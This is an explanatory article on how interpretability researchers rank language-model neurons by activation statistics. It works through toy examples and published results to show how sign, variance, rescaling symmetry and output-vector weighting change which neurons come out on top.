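# Ranking neurons by activation statistics, and what sign and variance do to the ranking

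## What is a neuron ranking, and what numbers go into it?

A neuron ranking is a list of a language model's neurons, sorted by a score computed for each one. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, rely on these rankings because models have too many neurons to study one at a time. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, has 9,728 neurons in each of its 36 MLP layers, or about 350,000 in total (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *RACE*). The score is often a simple statistic, such as how active the neuron is on average when the model runs on some text.

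### The neuron and what it adds

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has its own long vector of numbers, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the vector and adds its output to it. A layer has two modules, attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP works on each position separately.

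The output of an MLP is a sum with one term per neuron. Neuron j computes a single number from the residual stream, its activation aⱼ. That number multiplies a vector wⱼ, the neuron's output vector, which training has fixed and which stays the same for every text. The products add up to the module's update to the residual stream:

Δr = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

A neuron's output vector sets the direction in which it can move the residual stream, and its activation sets how far it moves the stream at one position. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares each neuron to a memory cell and treats the activation as a coefficient that is never negative. Newer models mostly use gated MLPs, in which the activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore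 count each such neuron as two features, one for each sign.

*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) points out that each channel of an attention module's combined output is also a number that multiplies a fixed vector, although this number draws on several token positions. The word "neuron" can therefore refer to channels of both modules. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a neuron as one row of a weight matrix, including matrices whose outputs never go directly into the residual stream.

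In a toy module with three neurons and a residual stream of two numbers, the output vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the activations are 5, 4 and 2. The products are (5, 0), (0, 4) and (−2, 0), which add up to (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The third neuron is active, but its product points away from the module's total. Wang and colleagues measure this with a signed contribution, the part of a neuron's product that lies along the direction of the total (positive) or against it (negative). The contributions here are 3, 3.2 and −1.2. They sum to 5 because a module's contributions always sum to the length of its total.

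Many researchers doubt that single neurons are the right thing to rank, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They instead train transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for an MLP layer and have their own features. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many of these features closely match a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models they tested, such features made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations. However, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features only at the top of their activation range, and were noticeably harder to interpret across the full range. This matters for rankings by average activation, because the average includes the full range.

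### What people use rankings for

One use of a neuron ranking is to find the neurons involved in a particular task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines the neurons involved in subject–verb agreement, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". It lists one neuron in layer 29 that is active before forms of "be" in more than one language.

Another use is to save computation, either by pruning neurons permanently or by skipping some for a given task. *SelectInfer* (2026), a system for running models on small devices, selects the 40% most active neurons for each of ten small batches of prompts per dataset. The selected sets overlap by 58.6% to 69.5% between batches of the same task and by about 24% to 26% between tasks. If overlap means shared neurons divided by neurons in either set, two random selections of 40% would overlap by 25%, so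 the overlap between tasks would be about what chance produces.

Researchers also use rankings when they try to change what a model does. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) steers a vision–language model by freezing it and learning only a scaling factor for each top-ranked neuron, which turns that neuron up or down. Safety researchers similarly use rankings when they edit a model so that it refuses harmful requests.

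### From inputs to a tested list

The procedure has six steps, and every one of them leaves a choice open.

1. Choose the inputs. For code, Wang and colleagues use the 378 Python problems of a benchmark called MBPP+; for mathematics, the 500 problems of MATH-500. The number of inputs is N.
2. Record a value for every neuron. One token position in one input at which this happens is an observation, and n is the number of observations. Wang and colleagues record at every token that the model generates in its answers, which gives n = 98,560 for MBPP+ and 705,426 for MATH-500. Wang, Hu and Jiang record only at the last token of the input.
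3. Summarise each neuron's values in one score. The formula that does this is the ranking rule.
4. Sort, either across the whole model or within each layer. Wang and colleagues sort within each layer and module, because their scores rise with depth and a single list would consist mostly of neurons from late layers.
5. Cut the list at some point, such as the top five neurons per layer or the top 1%.
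6. Test whether the neurons above the cut matter.

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of models that judge cognitive impairment from speech, follows the same steps but makes different choices. It draws 15 recordings from each class and logs only the gate part of each activation, at the prompt positions. It computes how often the gate is positive for each class. Neurons that are active about equally often for both classes score near zero. The study sorts all the decoder's MLP neurons in one list and keeps the top 0.5%.

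The summary in step 3 can discard much of the information in a neuron's activations. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) looks for neurons tied to one human language by measuring how often each neuron is active in each language and keeping those whose activity is concentrated in one or two of them. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes such counts because a neuron may be positive equally often in two languages while its values lie in clearly separate ranges. Comparing the full distributions can reveal this difference, which a count of positive values misses.

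The usual method for step 6 is suppression, which sets the activations of the chosen neurons to zero while the model runs and compares its performance with and without them. Removing any units can push a model into states that did not occur in training, so Eswar and colleagues also remove the same number of units at random to check that the damage depends on which units are removed.

Gradient-based attribution instead scores neurons by starting from one output of the model, such as the score of the correct answer token, and working backwards through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it. This takes far more computation than a simple statistic. Wang and colleagues measured two such methods at about 144 times the computation of an ordinary forward run, compared with 0.63 times for their own scoring method.

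### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

Most ranking rules based on activation statistics combine a few ordinary quantities. The mean is the sum of a neuron's n recorded values divided by n. The standard deviation measures how much the values vary across observations. It is calculated by subtracting the mean from every value, squaring the differences, adding them up, dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root. More data give a better estimate of the standard deviation but do not make it smaller, because it describes the neuron's behaviour rather than uncertainty about that behaviour.

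The standard error measures how uncertain the estimated mean is. For independent observations, it equals the standard deviation divided by √n. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* gives an example in which blood sugar measurements from 36 people have a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, so the standard error is 30/√36 = 5 mg/dL. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* lists confusing the standard error with the standard deviation as a common mistake, and warns that in large samples the standard error is tiny even when the values vary a lot.

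Neuron recordings are very large samples. MBPP+ gives 98,560 observations, so √n is about 314, and a neuron whose standard deviation is three times its mean would have a standard error of only about 1% of the mean. This calculation assumes that the observations are independent, but they are not, because neighbouring tokens in an answer have much in common. The observations come from 378 problems, with about 261 tokens per problem. If all the tokens in an answer repeated one another, the effective sample size would be 378 and the standard error would be about 16 times larger. The true standard error is presumably between these two values.

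### Five neurons, and which should come first

Five invented neurons, with eight observations each, illustrate the differences. For simplicity, the example assumes that a neuron's activation and its signed contribution always have the same size, so only their signs can differ.

| Neuron | Signed contributions | Mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
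| A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.057 |
| B | 3, −3, 3, −3, 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 3 | 3.21 | 1.13 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.24 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.010, 0.011, 0.009, 0.010, 0.010, 0.011, 0.009, 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.00076 | 0.00027 |
| E | −2.0, −1.8, −2.2, −1.9, −2.1, −2.0, −1.8, −2.2 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.057 |

Sorting the neurons by mean absolute value gives the order B, E, C, A, D, while sorting them by mean gives C, A, D, B, E. B drops from first to fourth and E from second to last, though the neurons are the same.

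The right order depends on what the list is for. If a researcher wants the neurons that dependably supply part of the module's output whenever the model writes Python, A is the obvious choice. For this purpose, Wang and colleagues look for contributions with a large positive mean and a small variance. B fails because its sign keeps changing, and C fails because a single observation accounts for its whole mean.

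An engineer who wants to save time by leaving neurons out can drop D, which never adds more than 0.011, but should keep B. Leaving B out changes the module's output by 3 at every observation, even though those changes average to zero.

C would interest someone looking for a neuron that responds to a rare phrase. Such a neuron would produce seven zeros and a 12 if the phrase occurred once in eight tokens, but a fluke would look the same. C's standard error is as large as its mean, so eight observations are too few to tell which explanation is right.

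The order changes again when neurons are ranked by how much they make other neurons vary. Knittel and Pfister score an earlier neuron's effect on the variation of a later one. The score grows with the variance of the earlier neuron's activation and with how well its output vector matches the later neuron's input weights. If the five match equally well, C ranks first and B second, with A and E far behind. The score suits their test, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average instead of with zero. Replacing A's activation with its average changes its contribution by at most 0.2, while setting it to zero removes between 0.8 and 1.2. A's activation is almost constant, so its importance depends on whether one counts that constant contribution.

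A large standard deviation can reflect a consistent response to the input rather than noise. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a neuron in layer 14 whose activation averages 2.88 when the subject of the sentence is plural and −0.06 when it is singular. On an even mix of the two, its mean would be 1.41 and its spread would be wide, even though the neuron tracks grammatical number quite precisely. B might be a similar neuron, positive on plural subjects and negative on singular ones. To find out, a researcher would need to know which sentence each value came from, as well as the standard deviation.

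The same study of syntax also found real neurons that resemble E, in that they push the model away from the correct verb form. Replacing one of these neurons at a time with its average activation increased the model's margin for the correct form by 2.7% to 7.0%. These neurons oppose the correct answer, whereas E opposes its own module's output, and a neuron can do one without the other. Still, someone looking for neurons that suppress a behaviour would want E near the top of the list, and sorting by mean puts it at the bottom.

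## What does a ranking by average activation measure?

E keeps a high place when a researcher sorts neurons by mean absolute activation, because the score drops the sign before it averages. For neuron j, with activation aⱼ(t) at observation t, the formula is

Mⱼ = ( |aⱼ(1)| + |aⱼ(2)| + … + |aⱼ(n)| ) / n

The score measures how far a neuron's activation typically is from zero. It ranks the five invented neurons in the order B, E, C, A, D.

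### Versions of the rule

Published studies compute the average in different ways. Wang, Hu and Jiang compare HONES, their method for vision–language models, with a baseline named "mean activation magnitude". For each input, this baseline takes the neuron's largest activation over all token positions and drops its sign, then averages the results over the inputs. Neurons with high peaks therefore rank higher: if the eight values of each invented neuron came from a single input, C would score 12, B 3, E 1.8, A 1.2 and D 0.011, which moves C from third place to first. Because the baseline takes the maximum before dropping the sign, a neuron with activations of 0.1 and −8 in one input scores 0.1 rather than 8.

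RACE has an activation-only control called "Act. Mean", which averages a neuron's activation over the observations without using its output vector. The name doesn't make clear whether the average is of absolute or signed values, but Wang and colleagues use |aⱼ| for a neuron's activation strength, which suggests absolute values. If the values are signed, a neuron with strong activations that are positive half the time and negative the other half would score near zero instead of near the top.

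Similar scores appeared earlier in pruning. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 pruning method by Sun and colleagues, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations that reach it and deletes the weights with the smallest products. If an activation is already close to zero, setting it to zero hardly changes the module's output. This is a good reason to remove D, but it is less useful for understanding the neurons at the other end of the list, where interpretability researchers look.

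### Counting how often a neuron is active

Activation frequency is the share of observations at which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, usually zero. With a threshold of zero, the frequencies in the table are 1 for A and D, 0.5 for B, 0.125 for C and 0 for E. D now ties for first place, although its activation never exceeds 0.011, because frequency doesn't measure how far an activation exceeds the threshold.

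A related rule ranks neurons by the entropy of this frequency p, which is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The entropy is largest when a neuron is active half the time and zero when it is always or never active. This rule would rank B first and C second, with A, D and E tied at zero.

Wang, Hu and Jiang test both rules, again using each neuron's maximum over the token positions of an input. This makes frequency a coarse measure when inputs are long, and an image can fill several hundred token positions. By a rough calculation, a neuron with an independent 1% chance of being positive at each position would have a positive maximum in 99.8% of inputs with 600 positions. Many neurons would then have frequencies close to 1, and small chance differences would decide their order.

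Le (2026), in *Support or Magnitude?*, used an activation-frequency score to choose 30,000 training examples from a pool of about 100,000, then fine-tuned three small models on them and tested the models on five benchmarks. Among six selection methods, the activation score had an average rank of 3.60, worse than the 2.73 for random choice (lower is better). Because Le scored examples and not neurons, the result is only indirect evidence about neuron rankings.

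### Comparing inputs with and without a concept

A neuron with a high average activation on Python code may be just as active on recipes and news reports, so the average alone does not show that the neuron has anything to do with Python. To find out, a researcher can subtract the neuron's mean activation on inputs without Python from its mean on inputs with it.

If a neuron's activation is a constant b, plus an extra s whenever the concept is present, its mean is b + s with the concept and b without it. The difference is s, however large b is. A neuron that always fires at the same strength therefore scores zero.

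*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) introduced a ranking of this kind, called Probeless. It drops the sign of the difference and, when an attribute has more than two values, sums the differences over all pairs of values. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) defines the same method as the mean with the concept minus the mean without it, and keeps the sign. In both studies, a "neuron" is one of the 768 coordinates of a word's representation at a given layer, not a channel of an MLP.

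The two definitions can give quite different lists. Suppose the values of the five invented neurons are activations, and that observations 1, 3, 5 and 7 have a plural subject while the others have a singular one. The differences are 6 for B, −3 for C, −0.05 for A and E, and −0.001 for D. Without the signs, B comes first and C second. With the signs, B still comes first, but D comes second and C last. Either way, A and E, which are always active, end up far behind B. C's place depends on one observation, because its difference would have been +3 if its single 12 had fallen on a plural subject.

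Antverg and Belinkov tested Probeless on a multilingual model, M-BERT. For grammatical number in layer 7, the top 100 neurons for Spanish and the top 100 for French had 70 in common, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Antverg and Belinkov also modified the top-ranked neurons and measured how the model's predictions changed. They report that Probeless more often picked neurons the model uses than two rankings derived from trained classifiers did. Probeless did less well than those rankings when they measured how accurately a classifier could read the attribute from the chosen neurons.

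Fan and colleagues compared six ranking methods by how much each agrees with the others. For parts of speech in BERT, they measured the overlap between each method's top neurons and a consensus list built from the other methods. Probeless scored 0.532, the others between 0.169 and 0.514, and a random list 0.021. Agreement is weaker evidence than an intervention because methods can share a flaw, and they acknowledge that a group of similar methods could dominate the consensus. But they had a reason not to use classifier accuracy, since a classifier trained on 100 random neurons reached 92%, the same as one trained on the 30 neurons that Probeless ranked highest.

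A ranking that compares neurons with a concept can still select neurons that always fire. One of the six methods takes the tokens where a neuron exceeds a threshold or the concept is present, and scores the neuron by the fraction of them where both are true. Fan and colleagues suspect that this method may select neurons that exceed the threshold whatever the concept. This can happen with a fixed threshold. If half the tokens have the concept, a neuron that fires on every token scores 0.5, while one that fires on 40% of the concept's tokens and nowhere else scores 0.4. Subtracting the firing rate on tokens without the concept from the rate on tokens with it would reverse the order, giving the first neuron 0 and the second 0.4.

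Subtraction can also lower the rank of a neuron that the task requires. A model may need neuron A to write Python even if it also needs A for everything else. A difference of means identifies neurons that respond to the concept, and a plain average on Python text identifies neurons that are active there, but neither shows which neurons the task requires.

### What the activation leaves out

A ranking by average activation ignores the output vector, which is the other factor in what a neuron adds to the residual stream.

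The direction of a neuron's output vector can change the ranking. In the toy module with three neurons, the first neuron has the highest activation, 5 against 4 for the second, but the second has the highest signed contribution, 3.2 against 3, because the module's total points more along the second neuron's vector. In a real module, thousands of products partly cancel. Wang and colleagues point out that a neuron can be strongly active and still contribute little if most of its output lies in directions that other neurons cancel. The average activation also doesn't show whether a neuron adds to the total, opposes it, or switches between the two.

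Spread disappears as well. A neuron with a steady activation of 1.5 would have exactly the same score as C.

Wang, Hu and Jiang also object that a very active neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, inhibit the behaviour in question, or add information that later attention heads never pass on.

### The same model with a different ranking

A more basic problem is that the size of an activation depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a gated MLP, neuron j computes

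aⱼ = g(vⱼ · x) × (uⱼ · x)

where x is the vector that enters the MLP, vⱼ holds the neuron's "gate" weights, uⱼ holds its "up" weights, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. Now multiply all the up weights by a number c and divide the output vector wⱼ by the same number:

1. The activation becomes g(vⱼ · x) × (c uⱼ · x) = c aⱼ.
2. The output vector becomes wⱼ / c.
3. Their product is c aⱼ × wⱼ / c = aⱼwⱼ, exactly as before.

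For every input, the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream as before, so the model produces the same outputs, apart from rounding errors. But the neuron's mean absolute activation is now |c| times as large.

With c = 1,000, D's mean absolute activation rises from 0.010 to 10, which puts it ahead of B, but its effect on the residual stream is still tiny. The same rescaling can move any neuron that is ever active to any place in the list. It also multiplies a difference of means between MLP activations by c.

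A positive c does not change a neuron's activation frequency, because the same activations stay positive. With c = −1, every activation changes sign, so a neuron that was positive at all observations becomes positive at none, even though the model again behaves exactly as before. A frequency computed from the gate part alone stays the same in both cases, because it does not depend on the up weights.

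How much this distorts the ranking in a real model depends on how much the lengths of the output vectors vary within a layer. Many developers train with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours one value of c for each neuron. The part of the penalty that depends on c is c²‖uⱼ‖² + ‖wⱼ‖²/c², where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and it is smallest when the up weights and the output vector have equal lengths after rescaling. Output vectors can still differ in length between neurons. If the lengths differ by a few per cent, the ranking by activation is nearly unaffected, but it can change a great deal if some are several times longer than others. Anyone with the weights can measure these lengths without running the model.

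### Weighting by the length of the output vector

The obvious repair is to multiply each neuron's mean absolute activation by the length of its output vector:

Lⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ × Mⱼ

Rescaling multiplies one factor by |c| and divides the other by |c|, so the score stays the same. The score is the average distance by which the neuron moves the residual stream. Setting that neuron alone to zero changes the module's output by the same average distance. For D after rescaling, the weighted score is 1,000 times smaller than the unweighted one, and D returns to last place.

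Weighting the score corrects only for scale. Two neurons with opposite output vectors and equal activations cancel completely, yet both can have high weighted scores. Later layers may also respond strongly to a small change in one direction and hardly at all to a large change in another. Because the score uses only the average size of the activations, C still ties with a steady neuron.

Some rules also take the direction into account. RACE uses the signed contribution, and HONES compares each neuron's product aⱼwⱼ with a direction that favours the correct answer. Both start from this product, so rescaling a neuron doesn't change their scores.

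### How the baseline performs

Wang, Hu and Jiang compared the activation statistics with HONES on two models of about seven billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. HONES first finds the attention heads that matter for a task by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measuring how much performance drops. It then scores an MLP neuron by how much its contribution to the correct answer shrinks when those heads are replaced. The researchers ranked neurons on 7,000 images, suppressed the top 1% under each rule and tested the models on 3,000 other images.

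The table gives the scores after suppression for three of the four tasks. Question answering uses accuracy, captioning uses BLEU-4 (word overlap with human captions), and retrieval uses NDCG@5, which is higher when the right caption is nearer the top. Lower scores mean suppression did more damage.

| Rule for choosing neurons | LLaVA questions | LLaVA captions | LLaVA retrieval | Qwen questions | Qwen captions | Qwen retrieval |
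|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0.6520 | 0.1285 | 0.9328 | 0.6750 | 0.2240 | 0.9464 |
| Random choice | 0.6463 | 0.1255 | 0.9322 | 0.6587 | 0.2166 | 0.9450 |
| Entropy | 0.6310 | 0.1128 | 0.9244 | 0.6907 | 0.2101 | 0.9456 |
| Activation frequency | 0.5780 | 0.1174 | 0.9281 | 0.6410 | 0.1915 | 0.9446 |
| Mean activation magnitude | 0.6073 | 0.1132 | 0.9202 | 0.5260 | 0.2019 | 0.9402 |
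| HONES | 0.4740 | 0.1031 | 0.8635 | 0.4287 | 0.1684 | 0.8958 |

On the fourth task, reading text in images, the paper gives relative drops of 15.50% for mean magnitude, 10.40% for frequency and −1.87% for entropy on both LLaVA and Qwen. Independent measurements on two models would be very unlikely to match to two decimals in all three cases, so at least one set of numbers is probably a copying error.

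Over the other three tasks, the average relative drops on LLaVA are about equal, at 6.7% for mean magnitude and 6.8% for frequency. On Qwen, they are 10.9% for magnitude and 6.6% for frequency, and most of the difference comes from question answering. On a larger LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters, the text-reading figures are not duplicates, and the average drops over all four tasks are 9.2% for magnitude, 8.0% for frequency, 1.2% for random choice and 19.3% for HONES.

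Entropy is the weakest of the three statistics. Suppressing the neurons it selects even raised Qwen's accuracy on questions from 0.675 to 0.691. Wang, Hu and Jiang suggest that ranking by entropy may pick irrelevant or interfering neurons. But with 3,000 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.009, so the rise could also be due to chance.

Mean magnitude may beat random choice partly because setting a very active neuron to zero generally disturbs the model more than setting a nearly silent one to zero, whether or not the neuron has anything to do with the task. The random control contains as many neurons as the magnitude list, but presumably much less total activation. A random set with the same total activation would be a fairer comparison. The 1% also comes from one list for the whole model, so neurons from layers with generally larger activations can make up most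 of it.

The gap to HONES also reflects more than the difference in formulas. HONES uses the correct answers, which the activation statistics do not, and it takes activations at the last input token, whereas the statistics take the maximum over all positions.

Even so, the simple average is often hard to beat. When Wang, Hu and Jiang left out the attention-head step of HONES, the average drop over the three tasks in the table fell to 5.6% on LLaVA and 8.0% on Qwen, compared with 6.7% and 10.9% for mean magnitude. Considering a neuron's output vector therefore does not guarantee a better list.

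On question answering, the same researchers tested several more elaborate methods:

- Direct logit attribution, which scores a neuron by how far its product points towards the answer token, produced drops of 7.4% on LLaVA and 9.8% on Qwen. Mean magnitude produced 6.8% and 22.1%.
- Activation patching, which intervenes on groups of neurons, produced 18.0% and 20.1%.
- A gradient-based method called QRNCA produced 20.8% and 24.5%.

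Ranking by mean magnitude did far worse than patching and gradients on LLaVA, but on Qwen it beat patching and came close to the gradient method. The results differ too much between the two models to support a general verdict on the rule. In RACE's suppression tests on code, the activation-only control for MLP neurons came closer to the full method than either gradient-based method did.

The other argument for the baseline is that it takes little compute. On LLaVA, patching took about 82 seconds per example, QRNCA 47 seconds and HONES 8 seconds. A mean needs only one running total per neuron while the model processes its inputs, with no gradients, interventions or correct answers. It also works the same way for tasks with very different outputs, such as a one-word answer and a full caption, which is why Wang, Hu and Jiang use activation statistics as their baselines on all four tasks. Neither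 they nor Wang and colleagues test the version weighted by output-vector length, which would add one multiplication per neuron.

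## What changes when the sign is kept?

Mean absolute activation gives the same score to neuron E, which always subtracts 2 from its module's output, and a neuron that always adds 2. To tell them apart, a ranking rule has to keep a sign. It could keep the sign of the activation aⱼ or the sign of the effect, which depends on whether the neuron's product pushes some quantity up or down. These signs can differ because the output vector also has a direction. If the vector points away from a word, a negative activation pushes towards that word.

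In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe a neuron near the end of OLMo-7B, a language model with gated MLPs, that raises the probability of the token "when" if its activation is negative and lowers it if its activation is positive. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) also distinguishes positive from negative effects in image classifiers, where a highly active unit can lower the score of the class in question.

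### What a negative activation means

In a gated MLP the activation is g(vⱼ · x) × (uⱼ · x), the gate part times the up part. When the gate input vⱼ · x is well above zero, the activation takes the sign of the up part. If g is SiLU, a common choice, a gate input of 2 gives 1.76, so up parts of 3 and −3 produce activations of 5.3 and −5.3. A strongly negative gate input makes the activation almost zero. When the gate input is only mildly negative, g is slightly negative and the activation takes the opposite sign to the up part. For example, a gate input of −1 gives −0.27, so an up part of 3 produces −0.8.

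Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a neuron's large positive activations occur when x lies along the sum of its gate and up weights, and its large negative ones when x lies along their difference. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so the neuron works rather like two detectors, one adding and the other subtracting the same output vector.

Negative values inside the gate matter too. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) sets a small group of neurons to zero only where the input to their nonlinear function is negative. This sharply lowers the models' scores on two grammar tests, but doing the same to many more neurons outside the group leaves grammar largely intact.

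*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) found something similar for English. The researchers tried to make a model switch from English to six other languages by changing the gate values of the English neurons and of the target language's neurons. The output was in the intended language 75% of the time when they used English neurons whose average gate value on English text was negative, but only 15% of the time when they used those whose average was positive.

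### Flipping a neuron without changing the model

A negative activation can therefore have a real effect. But in a gated MLP, the sign convention for a neuron's activation is arbitrary. Multiplying the neuron's up weights and its output vector by −1 (the earlier rescaling with c = −1) flips the activation's sign, but the neuron still adds (−aⱼ) × (−wⱼ) = aⱼwⱼ to the residual stream.

Gerstner and Schütze state this symmetry directly. Kim (2026) proves it for positive c in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, and the same algebra covers the sign flip.

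A researcher can flip each neuron's sign independently. One MLP layer of Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons, so it has 2⁹⁷²⁸ versions that behave identically but differ in which activations are positive. Ordinary training gives no reason to prefer any of them, because the usual random starting weights are equally likely to have either sign and weight decay depends only on the squares of the weights.

The same sign flip works for an attention channel if it is applied to both the weights that compute the channel's value and the channel's output vector. When several attention heads share their values, the flip must also be applied to every output vector that uses the shared channel.

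Reversing the sign of the gate weights would change the model, because SiLU turns 2 into 1.76 but −2 into −0.24. The sign of the gate part therefore has a fixed meaning, unlike the sign of the full activation.

Any rule that averages signed activations has this problem. Wang and colleagues define the activation-only control in their table of formulas as the average of aⱼ, with the sign kept. If their experiments followed the printed formula, a steadily active MLP neuron would rank at the top or bottom of the control's list depending on an arbitrary sign.

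### Counting positive values

The study of language neurons measured how often activations are positive in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, using 50,000 tokens in each of seven languages. In the Llama model, the share of positive values for the gate part ranged from 16% to 48% across layers. For the full activation, which the study calls the gate–up product, the share was within 0.2 percentage points of 50% in every layer of both models.

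These shares pool all the neurons in a layer, so a share near one half could also come from a layer where half the neurons are always positive and half are always negative. A rough calculation suggests this is unlikely. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, and if each were equally likely to be always positive or always negative, the layer shares would typically differ from one half by 0.004. They actually differ by about 0.0006, which is consistent with each neuron being positive roughly 43% to 57% of the time.

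Counting positive values then reveals little about a neuron. The study compares its own rule with two that rely on such counts. The first, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), selects the neurons whose positive shares are spread most unevenly over the languages. The second adds a bonus for a high share in at least one language.

To test a rule, the researchers took the neurons it chose for a language and replaced their activations with their average on the other languages. Selectivity is the resulting rise in the model's prediction loss on the chosen language divided by the rise on the others. The table shows the mean selectivity when the rules choose neurons by the gate part and when they choose by the full activation. The replacement always happens at the gate, so only the choice of neurons differs.

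| Model and test text | LAPE, gate | LAPE, full | LAPE with bonus, gate | LAPE with bonus, full | Overlap, gate | Overlap, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wikipedia | 22.8 | 4.5 | 126.0 | 13.3 | 273.7 | 193.9 |
| Llama, FLORES+ | 40.5 | 5.8 | 307.0 | 17.5 | 641.2 | 318.4 |
| SmolLM3, Wikipedia | 28.2 | 7.4 | 89.5 | 8.8 | 296.5 | 187.3 |
| SmolLM3, FLORES+ | 43.3 | 9.8 | 189.7 | 12.9 | 632.1 | 372.3 |

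The two counting rules keep only 6% to 26% of their selectivity, while the study's own rule, in the "overlap" columns, keeps 50% to 71%. The exact ratios should be read with some caution because their denominators are tiny. On Llama, for instance, replacing the neurons that the overlap rule chose at the gate raised the loss on other languages by only 0.006 on average. But the counting rules keep about a quarter or less in all eight comparisons, which is hard to attribute to noise.

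The overlap rule works in four steps.

1. Build a histogram of the neuron's values for each language.
2. For every pair of languages, measure the area that the two histograms share, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical).
3. Split the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible.
4. Select the neuron if even this largest overlap is below a threshold, and assign it to the smaller group.

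The study attributes the counting rules' failure to the positive shares, which are close to one half in every language. A second reason is that the rules' results can change when a neuron's sign is flipped. Suppose a neuron's activation is positive on 90% of Japanese tokens and on 50% of tokens in each of the six other languages. Its LAPE entropy is 1.92, close to the maximum of 1.95. After a flip, the Japanese share is 10%, the others stay at 50%, and the entropy falls to 1.88. By LAPE, the neuron is now more language-specific, although the model hasn't changed. The overlap rule gives the same result before and after the flip, because mirroring all the histograms doesn't change the areas they share.

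### Measuring along the module's output

The overlap rule avoids the sign problem by checking only whether a neuron's values differ between languages, so it doesn't show whether the neuron supports or opposes anything. A rule that shows this has to combine the activation with the output vector and measure the result against a direction. Wang and colleagues use the module's total output as that direction, in a step they call residual-direction alignment.

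At one observation, let Δr be the sum of all the products aⱼwⱼ, and let ‖Δr‖ be its length. Dividing Δr by its length gives a vector d that points the same way and has length 1. The signed contribution of neuron j is

eⱼ = aⱼ × (wⱼ · d)

The dot product wⱼ · d is positive if the output vector points along the module's total and negative if it points against the total. The toy module's total is (3, 4), so d is (0.6, 0.8) and the third neuron's contribution is 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2.

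The formula also shows why a module's contributions always sum to the length of its total:

e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …) · d = Δr · Δr / ‖Δr‖ = ‖Δr‖

The last step holds because a vector's dot product with itself is its length squared. In practice, Wang and colleagues add a tiny constant to the length before dividing by it, to avoid division by zero, and this makes the sum slightly smaller.

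Flipping or rescaling a neuron also leaves every contribution unchanged, because either operation preserves the product aⱼwⱼ. The module's total is a sum of these products, so the total and d stay the same, and so does eⱼ, the dot product of aⱼwⱼ with d. For example, if the third toy neuron has activation −2 and output vector (1, 0) instead of 2 and (−1, 0), its contribution is −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, as before.

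Wang and colleagues also interpret the contribution as the rate at which the length of the module's output changes as one turns the neuron up or down. Turning the third toy neuron down by 1% lengthens the output by about 0.012, which is 1% of 1.2.

This holds only for small changes. Removing the first toy neuron, whose contribution is 3, shortens the output by only 0.53, from 5 to 4.47. It also rotates the output by 63 degrees, from (3, 4) to (−2, 4). The contribution doesn't reflect this rotation because it excludes the part of the neuron's product at right angles to the total. These parts sum to zero when all the neurons are active, but removing one neuron leaves the others' parts uncancelled.

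The formula also slightly favours positive values, because the total it compares each neuron's product with includes that product. If a neuron's output vector is at right angles to everything the other neurons write, its contribution is the squared length of its own product divided by the length of the total. This value is never negative. For a product of length 3 and a total of length 100, it is 0.09. A small positive contribution is therefore weak evidence that a neuron works together with the rest of the module.

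### What later layers do with it

The signed contribution describes one module at one point in the computation and does not measure what happens to the neuron's output afterwards. A later layer may erase that output, but the neuron's measured contribution stays the same. A neuron with a small contribution may also supply information that a later layer depends on.

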